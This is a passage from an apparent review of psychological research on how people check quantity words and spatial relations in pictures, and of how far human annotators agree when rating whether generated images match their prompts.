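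The best way to check an exact number depends on its size. A glance is enough for "three cups". For "twelve cups", an estimate with w at 0.2 has a standard deviation of 2.4, which is too large to tell twelve from eleven, so the viewer has to count.

### Pairing, comparing or subtracting

Pietroski and colleagues tested whether people understand "most" in terms of pairing. Twelve adults each saw 360 displays of yellow and blue dots, for 200 ms each, and answered the question "Are most of the dots yellow?" Each display had 5 to 17 dots of each colour, in one of four layouts. One layout scattered the dots at random, and another put the yellow dots in one column and the blue dots in another. In the other two, every dot of the less common colour had a partner of the other colour, either in scattered pairs or in rows, which should have helped anyone who was pairing the dots.

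Putting the dots in pairs made no difference. The Weber fraction was 0.32 for random dots, 0.33 for scattered pairs and 0.30 for rows. Accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers of dots in each colour, as expected if people were using the approximate number system. The Weber fraction dropped to 0.04 when the colours were in separate columns, because people could see which column was longer.

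Pairing would have worked better than estimating. When Pietroski and colleagues showed 24 other people scattered pairs and asked for the colour of the dots without partners, the Weber fraction was only 0.11. For 10 dots against 9, a Weber fraction of 0.33 corresponds to about 59% correct in the model, and 0.11 to about 75%. These 24 people saw only scattered pairs and knew what to look for, whereas the original 12 saw the layouts in random order. But the original participants could change methods, since they switched to judging length when the columns made that useful.

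Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of most*, then tried to separate comparing from subtracting by adding more colours. People can pick out all the blue dots at a glance, but not all the non-blue dots if those have several colours. Halberda and colleagues had already shown that, from one flash, a typical adult can estimate the total number of dots and the number in each of two colours, but no more. So in a display with four or five colours, people could not find the number of non-blue dots by adding up the other colours. Subtracting the number of blue dots from the total requires only those two estimates, however many colours there are.

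Twelve adults judged whether most of the dots were blue in 400 displays that lasted 150 ms and had two to five colours. They were equally accurate whatever the number of colours, with Weber fractions between 0.28 and 0.32. This suggests that they estimated the number of non-blue dots by subtracting the blue dots from the total. They seem to have done so even with two colours, when they could have compared blue with yellow directly. In other experiments, adults who simply judged which of two groups was larger were more precise, with Weber fractions of about 0.11 to 0.14.

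Lidz and colleagues concluded that the meaning of "most" itself biases people towards using subtraction. Under their Interface Transparency Thesis, people are biased towards checking a sentence by directly carrying out the operations in their mental representation of it.

The evidence for subtraction does not rule out another method, though, in which people compare the number of blue dots with half the total. This needs the same two estimates, so the number of colours should not affect it either. Lidz and colleagues set this method aside because of a separate experiment by Hackl on "most" and "more than half". Their claim about two-colour displays also depended on results from other people doing other tasks.

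### "More" and "most" with identical pictures

Knowlton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in Experiment 6 of *Linguistic meanings as cognitive instructions*. They showed 68 adults 100 displays of blue and yellow dots for 200 ms each. Some participants judged "The blue team painted more of the dots" and others judged "The blue team painted most of the dots". The team named was either blue or yellow. With only two colours, "more" and "most" are true of exactly the same pictures.

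Suppose there are 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones. Knowlton and colleagues propose that "more" leads people to compare 22 with 9, while "most" leads them to compare 22 with 31 − 22. The second calculation also gives 9, but with a larger error, because it combines the errors in two large estimates. These are the predictions from Hunter and Wellwood's formulas, with w at 0.2:

| | "More" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|
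| Comparison | 22 with 9 | 22 with 31 − 22 |
| Standard deviation for the blue dots | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Standard deviation for the yellow dots | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | √(6.2² + 4.4²) ≈ 7.6 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | √(4.4² + 1.8²) ≈ 4.8 | √(4.4² + 7.6²) ≈ 8.8 |
| Probability of a correct answer | 99.7% | 93% |

The formula for "most" assumes that people make a new estimate of the number of blue dots for each step. If they use the same estimate twice, its error counts twice, and the probability of a correct answer falls to about 89%.

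As predicted, people who judged "more" were more accurate than people who judged "most" at every level of difficulty. They took 1219 ms on average, against 1254 ms for "most", so they did not gain accuracy by taking more time. The Weber fraction was 0.20 for "more" and 0.24 for "most".

This gap is smaller than the theory predicts. If everyone in the "most" group had subtracted on every trial, and their underlying precision had matched the "more" group's, the fitted Weber fraction should have been about 0.35. Some people may have compared the two colours directly on some trials, or people may estimate the total more precisely than the model assumes. Knowlton and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between groups cannot show that every speaker understands "most" the same way.

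Their other experiments support the same account without relying on fitted curves. In one, children aged four to eight saw a picture and answered either "Did the blue team paint more of the dots?" or the same question with "most". The picture then disappeared, and the experimenter asked them to touch where the middle of the yellow dots had been. Children who had heard "most" were less accurate, although neither question had mentioned yellow. In another experiment, adults placed dots on a tablet to make a sentence true. They tended to keep the colours apart for "more" and mix them for "most", as if "most" had made them think of the dots as one group.

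### The word or the task?

Hackl's experiment, which Lidz and colleagues describe, revealed the dots gradually. Each press of the space bar showed the colours of a few dots and hid the previous ones. People took about as long overall to judge "Most of the dots are blue" as "More than half of the dots are blue", and were about as accurate, but they pressed the bar faster with "most". This was possibly because they kept track of how many more blue dots than other dots they had seen, whereas with "more than half" they thought about the total. This explanation is hard to reconcile with subtraction, which also uses the total. But Hackl's participants never saw all the colours at once, so a method that suited them might not suit people who see a whole picture briefly.

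Kotek, Sudo and Hackl (2015), in *Experimental investigations of ambiguity*, let people look at pictures for as long as they liked. When a picture had 11 blue dots and 10 yellow ones, 85% accepted "More than half of the dots are blue", but only 77% accepted "Most of the dots are blue". "Most" was still accepted less often when there were 12 blue dots and 8 yellow ones. Kotek and colleagues think this reflects ordinary usage, and cite a study of American English texts in which writers typically used "more than half" for 50 to 65% and rarely used "most" below 60%.

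Pietroski and colleagues' participants were less strict, accepting 10 yellow dots against 9 blue ones as "most" 94% of the time when the colours were in separate columns. They had answered the same question hundreds of times, often about nearly equal numbers of dots, which may have taught them that one extra dot was enough.

In a second experiment, Kotek and colleagues added a third colour. If a picture has 9 blue dots, 6 yellow and 5 red, blue is the largest group but not a majority. People accepted "most" for such pictures more often than "more than half", though almost always less than half the time. Kotek and colleagues classified 56 of 135 people as sometimes taking "most" to mean "the largest group". They based this on answers to some of the three-colour pictures, but the two groups also differed on pictures that weren't used to classify them. So annotators may disagree about whether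 an image satisfies "most of the balloons are blue" even if they all count the balloons correctly, and the designer of an automatic judge has to choose one meaning.

Kotek and colleagues also argued that the brief displays and the single repeated question had pushed Lidz and colleagues' participants towards methods like subtraction. In *On how verification tasks are related to verification procedures*, Hunter, Lidz and colleagues replied that Kotek and colleagues had investigated which pictures make the sentence true, while Lidz and colleagues had investigated how people check one of its meanings. The short displays limited the possible methods, but with two colours they still allowed direct comparison, which would have been more accurate. People were not just sticking with a method that worked for every number of colours, because Pietroski and colleagues had used only two colours and their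 participants did no better.

Hunter and colleagues also doubt that "most" has a second meaning, and they suggest a test. A person can both affirm and deny "My car is a lemon" at the same time without contradiction, because "lemon" can mean a fruit or a bad car. If "most" is ambiguous, some speakers should be able to do the same with "Most of the dots are blue".

Their reply deals with the objection about two-colour displays, but it doesn't show what people do when they have more time. For *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, Register, Mollica and Piantadosi showed about 300 people one picture each, with no time limit, then asked how they had reached their answer. When the picture had 9 dots of one colour and 10 of the other, scattered at random, almost half said they had counted. With 19 and 20 dots, more people estimated. When the 19 and 20 dots were arranged in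 pairs, about a fifth of people paired them off. Only people who saw the colours in separate lines compared the lengths of the lines.

These descriptions may be unreliable, because people do not always know how they reached an answer and one of the researchers sorted them into categories. Still, people who said they had estimated were faster and less accurate than those who said they had counted, as we would expect if the descriptions were right.

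In another experiment, Register and colleagues gave people either 4 or 20 pictures. Fewer people counted when they had 20 pictures to judge, and ten people said they started by counting and then switched to estimating. An annotator with hundreds of images might well make the same switch, so the order of the images could affect judgments about "most" and large exact numbers.

Register and colleagues also made pictures in which one colour had three times as many dots but the other covered three times the area. When they asked "Which has most? Yellow or Blue?", about a quarter of people chose by area rather than number.

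These results are consistent with the claim by Lidz and colleagues, which was that people have a bias towards one method, not that they follow a fixed rule. Hunter and Wellwood concede that an adult who carefully inspects 51 yellow dots and 49 blue ones is unlikely to subtract. The bias appears mainly in displays lasting a fifth of a second, so it is weak evidence of how annotators check "most" at their own pace. Their method probably depends more on the number of objects, the layout and the amount of work left.

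### "Every" and "no"

"Every cup is red" is true if the number of cups that aren't red is zero, and "No cup is red" is true if the number of red cups is zero. Pietroski and colleagues doubt that people think of these words in terms of numbers, since someone could presumably understand "every" without a concept of zero. The approximate number system is also little help for checking "every", because it cannot reliably distinguish 19 red cups out of 20 from 20 out of 20.

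A glance may still be enough if the exception stands out. People quickly find a single blue cup among red ones, but they would probably have to inspect the cups one at a time to find one with a small chip. The visual search experiments described earlier suggest that adults may give up such a search before inspecting everything. If so, their typical mistake will be to accept a description with "every" or "no" despite an exception they haven't seen.

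Young children make a different mistake. Suppose three boys in a picture are each riding an elephant and a fourth elephant has no rider. Adults normally accept "Every boy is riding an elephant", because the sentence is about the boys and each boy has an elephant. Many young children reject it and point to the spare elephant. Psychologists disagree about the reason. The children may misunderstand "every", or they may understand it but see no reason to doubt the sentence, and so assume the question must be about the extra elephant.

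"Most of the dots are blue" can also be true when every dot is blue. Knowlton and colleagues excluded 17 children, mainly three- and four-year-olds, who made the sentence true by placing only blue dots. These children may not have understood "most" as adults do. A person who asks an image generator for a bowl in which most of the apples are green probably expects to see at least one that isn't green.

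### What a short look can settle

The Weber fractions from Knowlton and colleagues' Experiment 6 give a rough idea of how reliable a look of 200 ms is. These are the probabilities of a correct answer that they imply:

| Larger and smaller group | "More" (w = 0.20) | "Most" (w = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 64% | 62% |
| 12 and 9 | 84% | 80% |
| 18 and 9 | 99% | 97% |

For 95% accuracy, the larger group has to be about 1.6 times the size of the smaller one with "more" and about 1.8 times with "most". Pietroski and colleagues, and Lidz and colleagues, found a Weber fraction of about 0.3 for "most", which would raise the required ratio to about 2.2. A brief look is therefore reliable for clear majorities but not for close ones.

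A brief look is reliable for exact numbers up to three or four, and for spotting an exception to "every" or "no" that differs sharply in colour from everything else. It is too short to confirm that a cake has exactly twelve candles, or that none of them has gone out. Dots on a plain background are easier to tell apart than most objects in a generated image, where candles may overlap or merge, so annotators will often need longer even for small numbers.

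## Experiments on spatial relations

"The kite is above the tree" and "The tree is above the kite" mention the same objects, so finding a kite and a tree in a picture isn't enough to tell which sentence is true. The viewer also has to work out where one object is relative to the other and which way "above" points. In the first sentence, psychologists call the kite the located object and the tree the reference object, because the speaker uses the tree to say where the kite is.

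### From sentence to verdict

In 1996 Logan and Sadler proposed that people understand such sentences through four processes, which Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle (2016) describe in *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*. To check "The kite is above the tree", a person would:

1. find the things in the picture that "kite" and "tree" refer to;
2. place a frame of reference on the tree, which is a set of axes that fixes which way is up, left and forward;
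3. lay a template for "above" over the tree, in line with those axes, which divides the surrounding space into good, acceptable and bad positions;
4. see where the kite falls in the template and judge how well "above" fits.

The kite's position is good if it is straight over the tree, acceptable if it is higher than the tree but off to the side, and bad if it is beside the trunk.

The axes can come from the viewer, the reference object or the environment, which give what linguists call the relative, intrinsic and absolute frames. *Spatial Language and Reference Frame Assignment* (Burigo and Coventry, 2004) uses the example "The car is behind the house". In the relative frame, the car is on the far side of the house from the viewer. In the intrinsic frame, the car is by the house's back wall, wherever the viewer stands. The absolute frame relies on something like gravity or the points of the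 compass, as in "north of the house".

Carlson-Radvansky and Logan later expanded the four processes to seven stages. In their version, people set up several frames at once and combine the templates, so a frame they don't choose can still affect their judgment. Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin had found evidence of this by turning the reference object on its side, so that its own top no longer pointed up. People's ratings of "above" then reflected a mixture of the frames. When everything in a picture is upright, the frames all give the same direction for "above", so the choice of frame doesn't affect the judgment.

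### One relation at a time

In 1994, Logan tested whether people see all the relations in a picture at once. Participants searched, for example, for a dash above a plus among pairs with the plus above the dash. Every pair contained the same two symbols, so only their arrangement distinguished the target. The search took over 60 ms longer for each item added to the display.

The difficulty came from the relation rather than from recognising the symbols. *Flexible visual processing of spatial relationships* (Franconeri, Scimeca and colleagues, 2012) reports that the search became easy when the target pair contained different objects from the other pairs, or when a cue showed people where to look. Practice did not help. However, the time added by each item may not be constant. *Modeling negatively accelerating search slopes in a relational search task* (Heaton and Hummel, 2024) describes seven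 similar experiments with larger displays, in which each extra item added less time as the displays grew.

Franconeri and colleagues proposed that people usually judge a single relation between two objects by shifting their attention towards one and registering the direction of the shift, even though it feels as if we take in both together. If attention moves left and lands on a red ball, the red ball is on the left. They made an exception for familiar arrangements, such as the features of a face, which people may recognise as a whole.

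To test this, the experimenters recorded the brain activity of 12 students, two of whom they later excluded. Each display showed a circle and a diamond on each side of a central point for 120 ms. The students kept their eyes on the central point and judged, for example, whether the orange circle was to the left or right of the cyan one. One of the two circles was always nearer the centre. Although the experimenters repeatedly told the students to attend to both at once, a brain signal that accompanies shifts of attention indicated a shift towards the nearer shape 200 to 300 ms after the display appeared. When the students also had to identify a blurred letter, attention shifted later, and towards the farther shape. The recordings cannot show that people needed these shifts to make the judgment.

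Roth and Franconeri (2012), in *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision*, tried to control where attention went. Participants read a question such as "Is red left of green?" and then saw eight displays, each with a red and a green circle. Usually one circle appeared up to 233 ms before the other, which should have drawn attention to it. Its position gave no clue to the answer, because the second circle could appear on either side. The 26 students in the analysis answered 15.5 ms faster on average when the object being located (here, the red circle) appeared first. For questions using "above" and "below", the same order made 14 other students 19.3 ms faster on average.

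These effects are small compared with the roughly three-quarters of a second people took to answer. They are also awkward to interpret, because if red is to the left of green, attention that starts on red has to move right to reach green, although the question is about "left". People would have to reverse the direction, which Roth and Franconeri consider counterintuitive but easy. They also concede that the early circle may have affected some step between seeing the picture and matching it to the words, rather than the perception of the relation itself.

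In *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?* (Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri, 2016), students memorised four consonants, which kept their verbal memory busy and so reduced the role of language. They then saw two coloured circles, one above the other, for 250 ms, long enough for most of them to move their eyes up or down once. Afterwards they identified a colour they had seen or said whether a particular circle had been the upper or the lower one. If their eyes had started between the circles, they recalled the position of the circle their eyes had moved to faster than that of the other circle, but recognised its colour no faster, as the attention account predicts. The results were harder to interpret when their eyes had started on one of the circles, because they then remembered that circle's colour especially well.

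Psychologists also disagree about which way attention moves. Logan and Sadler thought attention went from the reference object to the located object, but Roth and Franconeri's results suggest the reverse. In *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension*, Burigo and Knoeferle (2015) tracked people's eyes as they listened to German sentences like "The box is above the sausage". Listeners often looked from the box to the sausage, following the order of the words. They frequently looked back from the sausage to the box only when they had to wait until the sentence ended to judge it, and they were just as accurate when they didn't look back.

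Other researchers think people extract relations quickly and automatically. *The Processing Stages for Social Interaction Recognition* supports this view with examples like a person sitting on a chair. Familiarity may explain part of the disagreement, since a plus and a dash, unlike a person and a chair, have no usual arrangement. But *To Grasp the World at a Glance* argues that people need attention to process relations even between everyday objects, such as a lamp on a night stand. If people have to check unfamiliar relations one by one, an annotator may see at a glance that an image contains the right objects but need a separate look for each relation in the prompt.

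### Good, acceptable and bad positions

Spatial words fit some positions better than others. Hayward and Tarr (1995), in *Spatial language and spatial representation*, asked people to describe where one object was relative to another, or to rate how well a spatial word applied. People used the words most, and rated them highest, when the objects were lined up vertically or horizontally. In two further experiments, people were also best at remembering an object's position, or noticing that it had changed, when the objects were lined up this way. Hayward and Tarr concluded that the way language divides up space may come from the way people see it.

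Regier and Carlson's attentional vector-sum model, which Kluth and colleagues set out in detail, turns a position into a rating. For "above", imagine an arrow from every point of the reference object to the located object. The arrows that start nearest to the point directly below the located object count most, and the weight of the others falls off exponentially with distance from that point. The weighted arrows add up to a single direction. If δ is the angle between that direction and straight up, then

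rating = (intercept + slope × δ) × height

Researchers choose the intercept and slope to fit people's ratings. The height factor is close to 1 if the located object is well above the top of the reference object, and close to 0 if it is well below. With an intercept of 1, a slope of −1/90 per degree and a height factor of 1, an object straight overhead scores 1, one 30 degrees to the side scores 0.67 and one 60 degrees to the side scores 0.33.

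Kluth and colleagues also tested a version with the arrow reversed, running from the located object to the reference object. This version could also account for the original ratings, which covered 337 positions above ten reference objects. Ratings of this kind therefore can't show which way attention moves.

*An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking* (Khemlani, Bio and Trafton, 2026) reports a larger and simpler version of Hayward and Tarr's rating experiment. In it, 100 people saw pairs of circles labelled with letters and answered questions such as "Is the H ball above the W ball?" Each person answered 24 yes-or-no questions, six each for "above", "below", "left" and "right". The answers matched a geometric rule 94% of the time overall, and between 90% and 98% for every combination of word and distance. Some mismatches were probably slips, and others may have involved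 diagonal positions, where people can reasonably disagree about whether "above" applies.

For generated images, 94% is better seen as an upper bound than as a typical figure, because the displays contained only circles, which had no front, top or function, and each question was about one relation. Even at 94% per relation, a person checking five relations would match the rule on all five only 73% of the time, if the mismatches were independent.

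Khemlani and colleagues also built a computer model that locates the circles with an object detector, places them in a grid and reads the relation from the grid, much as a detector-based judge would. Its answers had a correlation of 0.94 with people's. But the researchers chose the best of 150 settings using the same data, so the model might fit new pictures less well.

### When position is not enough

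An object's function can affect whether a spatial word applies. Burigo and Coventry describe an experiment in which people rated an umbrella as more "over" a person when it kept the rain off than when the rain hit the person. Function influenced the ratings more than position did for "over" and "under", while position mattered more for "above" and "below".

But function affects "above" as well. *“What” Effects on “Where”* reports two experiments in which the function of the reference object changed where people applied "above" and "below". The object's centre of mass alone did not explain their judgments. For example, the best place for a coin "above" a piggy bank might be over the slot, even if the slot is at one end. A rule that compares only the objects' centres would miss this.

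The located object's orientation also matters. In Burigo and Coventry's third experiment, students rated sentences on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave "above" an average of about 6.3 when the located object was upright and about 5.5 when it was upside down in the same positions. The object's own top and bottom apparently influenced them, although the sentence was about its position relative to something else. A difference of less than one point is unlikely to change a yes/no verdict when an object is directly overhead, but it could in a borderline case.

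### Whose left?

Changing the frame of reference can reverse the verdict. Suppose the prompt is "a dog to the left of a man who is facing the viewer". The man's left is the viewer's right, so the dog belongs on one side of him if "left" is judged from the viewer's perspective and on the other if it is judged from the man's.

| Picture | Viewer's frame | Man's own frame |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left side of the picture | faithful | not faithful |
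| Dog on the right side of the picture | not faithful | faithful |

If the man has his back to the viewer, the dog is on the left of the picture in both the viewer's frame and his own. If he faces the right edge, the dog is behind his back in the viewer's frame, but in his own frame it is on the far side of him, where he might partly hide it. Another person in the scene would add another possible viewpoint, as *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) illustrates with a woman looking at a ball and a car.

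Two annotators could therefore agree about exactly where the dog is and still disagree about whether the image matches the description. *Tracking Down Abstract Linguistic Meaning* notes that speakers of most European languages mainly use the viewer's frame for words like "left", but that these languages also allow the object's own frame. According to *The role of scene type and priming in the processing and selection*, attempts to find out which frame people generally prefer have had ambiguous results.

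People's choice of frame also depends on what they have just seen and heard. In *Cued by What We See and Hear*, an experimenter gave people an example description and sometimes rotated the whole scene or only the reference object before they gave their own description. Both the example's wording and the rotation could influence which frame they used. In *Inhibition Accompanies Reference-Frame Selection*, people who had just ignored an available frame found it harder to use that frame on the next trial. An annotator might therefore be slower or less accurate when one prompt calls for the viewer's left and the next calls for the man's.

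Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by telling annotators which frame to use. Examples with feedback may also work, since *Tracking Down Abstract Linguistic Meaning* got people to adopt either frame just by marking their answers correct or incorrect. An automatic judge needs the same guidance, because a single verdict on the dog prompt depends on the frame, even if nobody chose one deliberately.

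Some prompts do specify the frame of reference. "A man holding chopsticks in his left hand" can only mean the man's own left. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) show a generated image that gets this wrong. They wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts and gave them to 22 image generators. In each pair, one prompt described a layout from the viewer's position and the other described the same layout from the position of an object in the scene.

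These are the average percentages of images with the required relation, for prompts about an object's left or right:

| Object's left or right, as seen in the picture | Viewer's frame | Object's own frame |
|---|---|---|
| On the same side | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| In another direction, such as nearer or farther away | 59.6% | 40.1% |
| On the opposite side | 68.5% | 18.8% |

Both prompts in a pair required the same layout, so the layout can't explain the drop to 18.8%. Gu and colleagues' automatic evaluator agreed with human verdicts on whole images 87.1% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. When the two frames were opposed and the evaluator could locate all the objects, 74.1% of images made from object-frame prompts had the target on the side of the picture that the word named, as if "left" meant the viewer's left. If a prompt doesn't specify the frame, a generator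 will therefore probably put the dog on the left side of the picture, and a judge that uses the man's frame will reject the image.

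## How people rate generated images, and how far they agree

Two annotators may disagree about whether "to the left of a man" means the man's left or the viewer's. A researcher testing an automatic judge still has to choose one answer as correct, and most use the majority verdict or the average rating. The judge then gets credit for agreeing with annotators, even about errors they usually overlook or forgive.

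Which kind of judge looks best can also depend on the set of human ratings used. Ramos and colleagues ran several existing judges on the same vision-language model and compared their scores with three sets of human ratings. A question-list judge narrowly beat a whole-prompt judge on TIFA160 (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.74). The whole-prompt judge was slightly ahead on RichHF-18K (0.66 and 0.64) and far ahead on GenAI-Bench (0.70 and 0.55). The three sets have different prompts, images and annotators, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the ranking.

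### Four ways to ask

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tried four annotation formats on the same prompts and generators. For "a wooden table with three cups and no spoon", they would work like this:

- Overall rating: the annotator rates how consistent the image is with the prompt, from 1 to 5.
- Question list: the annotator answers a yes/no question about each requirement, such as "Are there three cups?" Software writes the questions.
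- Word marking: the annotator clicks on the words that the image doesn't match, such as "three".
- Side by side: the annotator sees images from two generators and picks the more consistent one.

Every format also had an "unsure" option. Forty annotators judged images from four generators for 2,000 prompts, with three people on each image or pair. They completed about 108,000 tasks in 2,675 hours, or roughly a minute and a half per task. Word marking took about 30 seconds longer than an overall rating.

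The usual measure of agreement in this research is Krippendorff's alpha. It can be read like kappa, but it allows for any number of annotators and can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. These are the averages across generators, or pairs of generators:

| Format | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts written to test particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Word marking | 0.76 | 0.69 |
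| Question list | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Overall rating | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.55 |

People agreed more when the format split the prompt into parts. This may be partly because a score that averages several answers is less noisy than a single answer. Agreement on side-by-side choices was low, even though comparing two things is usually easier than rating one. One possible reason is that the prompt doesn't say which mistakes are worse. If one image has four cups and no spoon, and the other has three cups and a spoon, annotators have to decide for themselves. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) gave annotators who compared images a checklist of requirements, a "tie" button and an instruction to ignore style, which should remove some of the guesswork.

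Each format has its own weaknesses. Three people rated one image for "The raccoon holds the cat" 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, so they all noticed something wrong but penalised it differently. Another annotator gave a good picture of a giraffe in a field only 4, possibly because it was in black and white. With word marking, annotators agreed that an image did not match "There are more shirts than pizzas" but marked different words. For "A church without a steeple", the question list included both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?", which cannot both be answered "yes".

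Other formats can be more reliable than yes/no questions. Eldesokey and colleagues had the same six people check lettering in generated images in three ways. Agreement (alpha) was 0.63 when they decided whether the whole text was correct, 0.81 when they rated it on a scale, and 0.89 when they checked it word by word. A sign with one wrong letter is hard to pass or fail as a whole, but its words are easy to judge individually. The study used only yes/no questions for counts and spatial relations, so it doesn't show whether another format would work better there.

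### Rankings that depend on the format

On prompts from existing collections, Wiles and colleagues' annotators ranked SD 1.5 second of four generators and Imagen last when they marked words or gave overall ratings. When they answered questions instead, the two generators swapped places. "Unsure" answers may have contributed to the difference, since they made up 44% of the word-marking responses for Imagen and 13% for SD 1.5. On prompts written to test particular skills, annotators ranked Muse first and SD 1.5 last in all three formats.

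Some changes in rank came from differences of only 0.01 in the average score. SDXL had the highest average on the existing prompts in all three formats, but when Wiles and colleagues tested for statistical significance, they found it about level with Muse. Individual images are even harder to rank consistently. Even on a subset of prompts chosen for high agreement, scores from each of the three formats predicted the side-by-side choice only about 71% of the time.

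### The rating sets behind most tests of judges

TIFA160 is the smallest of the three sets that Ramos and colleagues used. *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 160 prompts, 800 images from five generators and 1,600 ratings on a five-point scale, only two per image. Besides alignment scores, RichHF-18K has marks on individual words, the format that Wiles and colleagues borrowed.

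*GenAI-Bench* (2024) has 1,600 prompts from professional designers. About half involve counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning, and the rest involve only objects, attributes and simple relations. Three annotators rated each image or video from 1 ("Does not match at all") to 5 ("Matches exactly"). A 4 meant "a few minor discrepancies" and a 2 meant "significant discrepancies", so if a prompt ruled out spoons, an image with a spoon at the edge of the table could get either score. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives the same two figures for an earlier round with 527 of the prompts, so the figures may not describe the full set.

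Han and colleagues built a much larger set, with 4,000 prompts and 40,000 images. Annotators rated each image overall and marked whether it matched each element of the prompt. They could also flag a prompt as meaningless or as badly split up by the software. When an image's three ratings differed by two points or more, the researchers collected more, up to six in all, and used the average.

Earlier studies often gave readers no way to judge the quality of their ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation, and none of the 20 that included human ratings reported how far the annotators agreed. In its pilot, more specific questions and labels raised agreement on how well images matched the prompt from an alpha of 0.07 to 0.26. In the main study, alpha was 0.48 for ordinary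 photo captions but 0.19 for DrawBench, a collection of deliberately difficult prompts.

### Time and attention

Otani and colleagues also compared four groups of online workers, each selected by different criteria, on the same 200 images:

| Selection (all adults) | Median time per image | Alpha for match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 12 s | 0.10 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 16 s | 0.26 |
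| The same, and passed a short test | 20 s | 0.40 |
| "Master" status on the platform | 25 s | 0.44 |

The slower groups agreed more, but they were also different people, so the table doesn't prove that slowing the fastest group down would make its members agree more. The fastest group also gave generated images a higher average rating for matching the prompt, 4.63 out of 5 compared with about 4.2 in the other groups, which may be because hurried annotators miss mistakes.

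An experiment on image labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) suggests the same. An annotator decided whether each photograph showed what its label named. The researchers' correction for human error implies that the annotator accepted 29% of the wrong labels and rejected none of the right ones. A label is much simpler than a prompt, so the figure may not apply to generated images.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) limited experts to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) describes easy test questions for catching people who aren't paying attention, though someone can pass these and still overlook a small object such as a spoon. Annotators who corrected AI-written image descriptions for *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) found it hard to stay vigilant because the drafts were surprisingly sophisticated. Wrong prepositions were a common subtle error in these drafts.

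Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. For *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), 249 people answered "Does the image align with the prompt?" for 8,295 images, with three people rating each image, and agreed 80.3% of the time. If this figure is the agreement between pairs of annotators, and they answered yes 70% of the time, two people would agree on 58% of the images by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.53.

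### Ambiguous prompts, ambiguous images and slips

Annotators can disagree because the prompt has two meanings, the image is unclear, or someone made a mistake. Majority voting works well only for some mistakes.

An ambiguous prompt causes disagreement on many of the images made from it, and the same annotators should tend to take the same side each time. Suppose 60% of annotators judge "a dog to the left of a man" from the viewer's position and 40% from the man's. If the man faces the viewer and the dog is on the left of the picture, a majority of three annotators will pass the image about 65% of the time. The verdict depends on which annotators happened to get the image, even though none of them made a mistake. With more annotators the verdict becomes stable, but it still reflects only one meaning. It would be better to clarify the prompt or record a verdict for each meaning.

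Wiles and colleagues found that the prompts that divided annotators across all the generators and formats were much longer than the prompts people agreed on, averaging 173 characters against 54 in the existing collections. The divisive prompts included vague descriptions ("a futuristic sculpture") and chains of relations, such as soup that has to be behind one thing, to the left of another and below a third. But long prompts also give people more chances to make mistakes, so disagreement doesn't prove that a prompt is ambiguous.

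If the disagreement comes from an ambiguous image, annotators should still agree on other images from the same prompt. For example, two candles may have merged so that nobody can tell whether there are eleven or twelve. If half of all annotators would say twelve, a majority vote of three is equally likely to go either way, and adding more people doesn't help. The correct label is "unclear", which a vote between yes and no can't produce.

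Annotators may also answer "unsure" because they don't know what something should look like. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, 63% of answers were "unsure". With three reference pictures beside the image, the share fell to 2.5%, so the images themselves had rarely caused the uncertainty.

Slips should be more scattered, with one person disagreeing on an image that the others find easy. They may be more common when someone works fast or is tired, and that person would probably correct them on a second look. If each annotator independently makes a mistake on 10% of images, a majority vote of three is wrong on only 2.8%.

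Voting helps less when mistakes are easy to miss. If each annotator overlooks 29% of errors, as in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a majority of three still overlooks about 20% if their mistakes are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same errors. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), where annotators looked for errors in image descriptions, the researchers reviewed an item themselves if one trusted annotator, or any two annotators, called it incorrect. With three trusted annotators and the same miss rate, only 2.4% of errors would escape review, again assuming independent mistakes, but the researchers would have more false alarms to check.

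### Do the laboratory effects carry over?

In experiments on negation, people make the most mistakes on true negative sentences. This suggests that annotators will sometimes reject an image that correctly leaves out what the prompt rules out, but the idea is untested. Annotators usually take at least ten seconds, compared with about two in the experiments, which should give them time to correct themselves.

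The closest evidence comes from Elfatairy and colleagues, whose annotators agreed less about negated requirements (a kappa of 0.60) than about affirmative ones (0.73). But the annotators answered only affirmative questions, such as "Is the bench wooden?", so the word "non-wooden" in the prompt may not have affected their agreement. The affirmative set also seems to have included many easy questions about whether an object was present. A direct test would show people the same images and ask half the people "Is the bench wooden?" and the other half "Does the image show a non-wooden bench?" If the laboratory effect carries over, the second group should wrongly reject more of the correct images.

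With "no spoon", annotators could also make the opposite mistake by stopping their search too soon and passing an image that contains a spoon. This seems the more likely mistake in a crowded scene, given how many wrong labels the annotator passed in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, but nobody appears to have compared how often the two mistakes occur.

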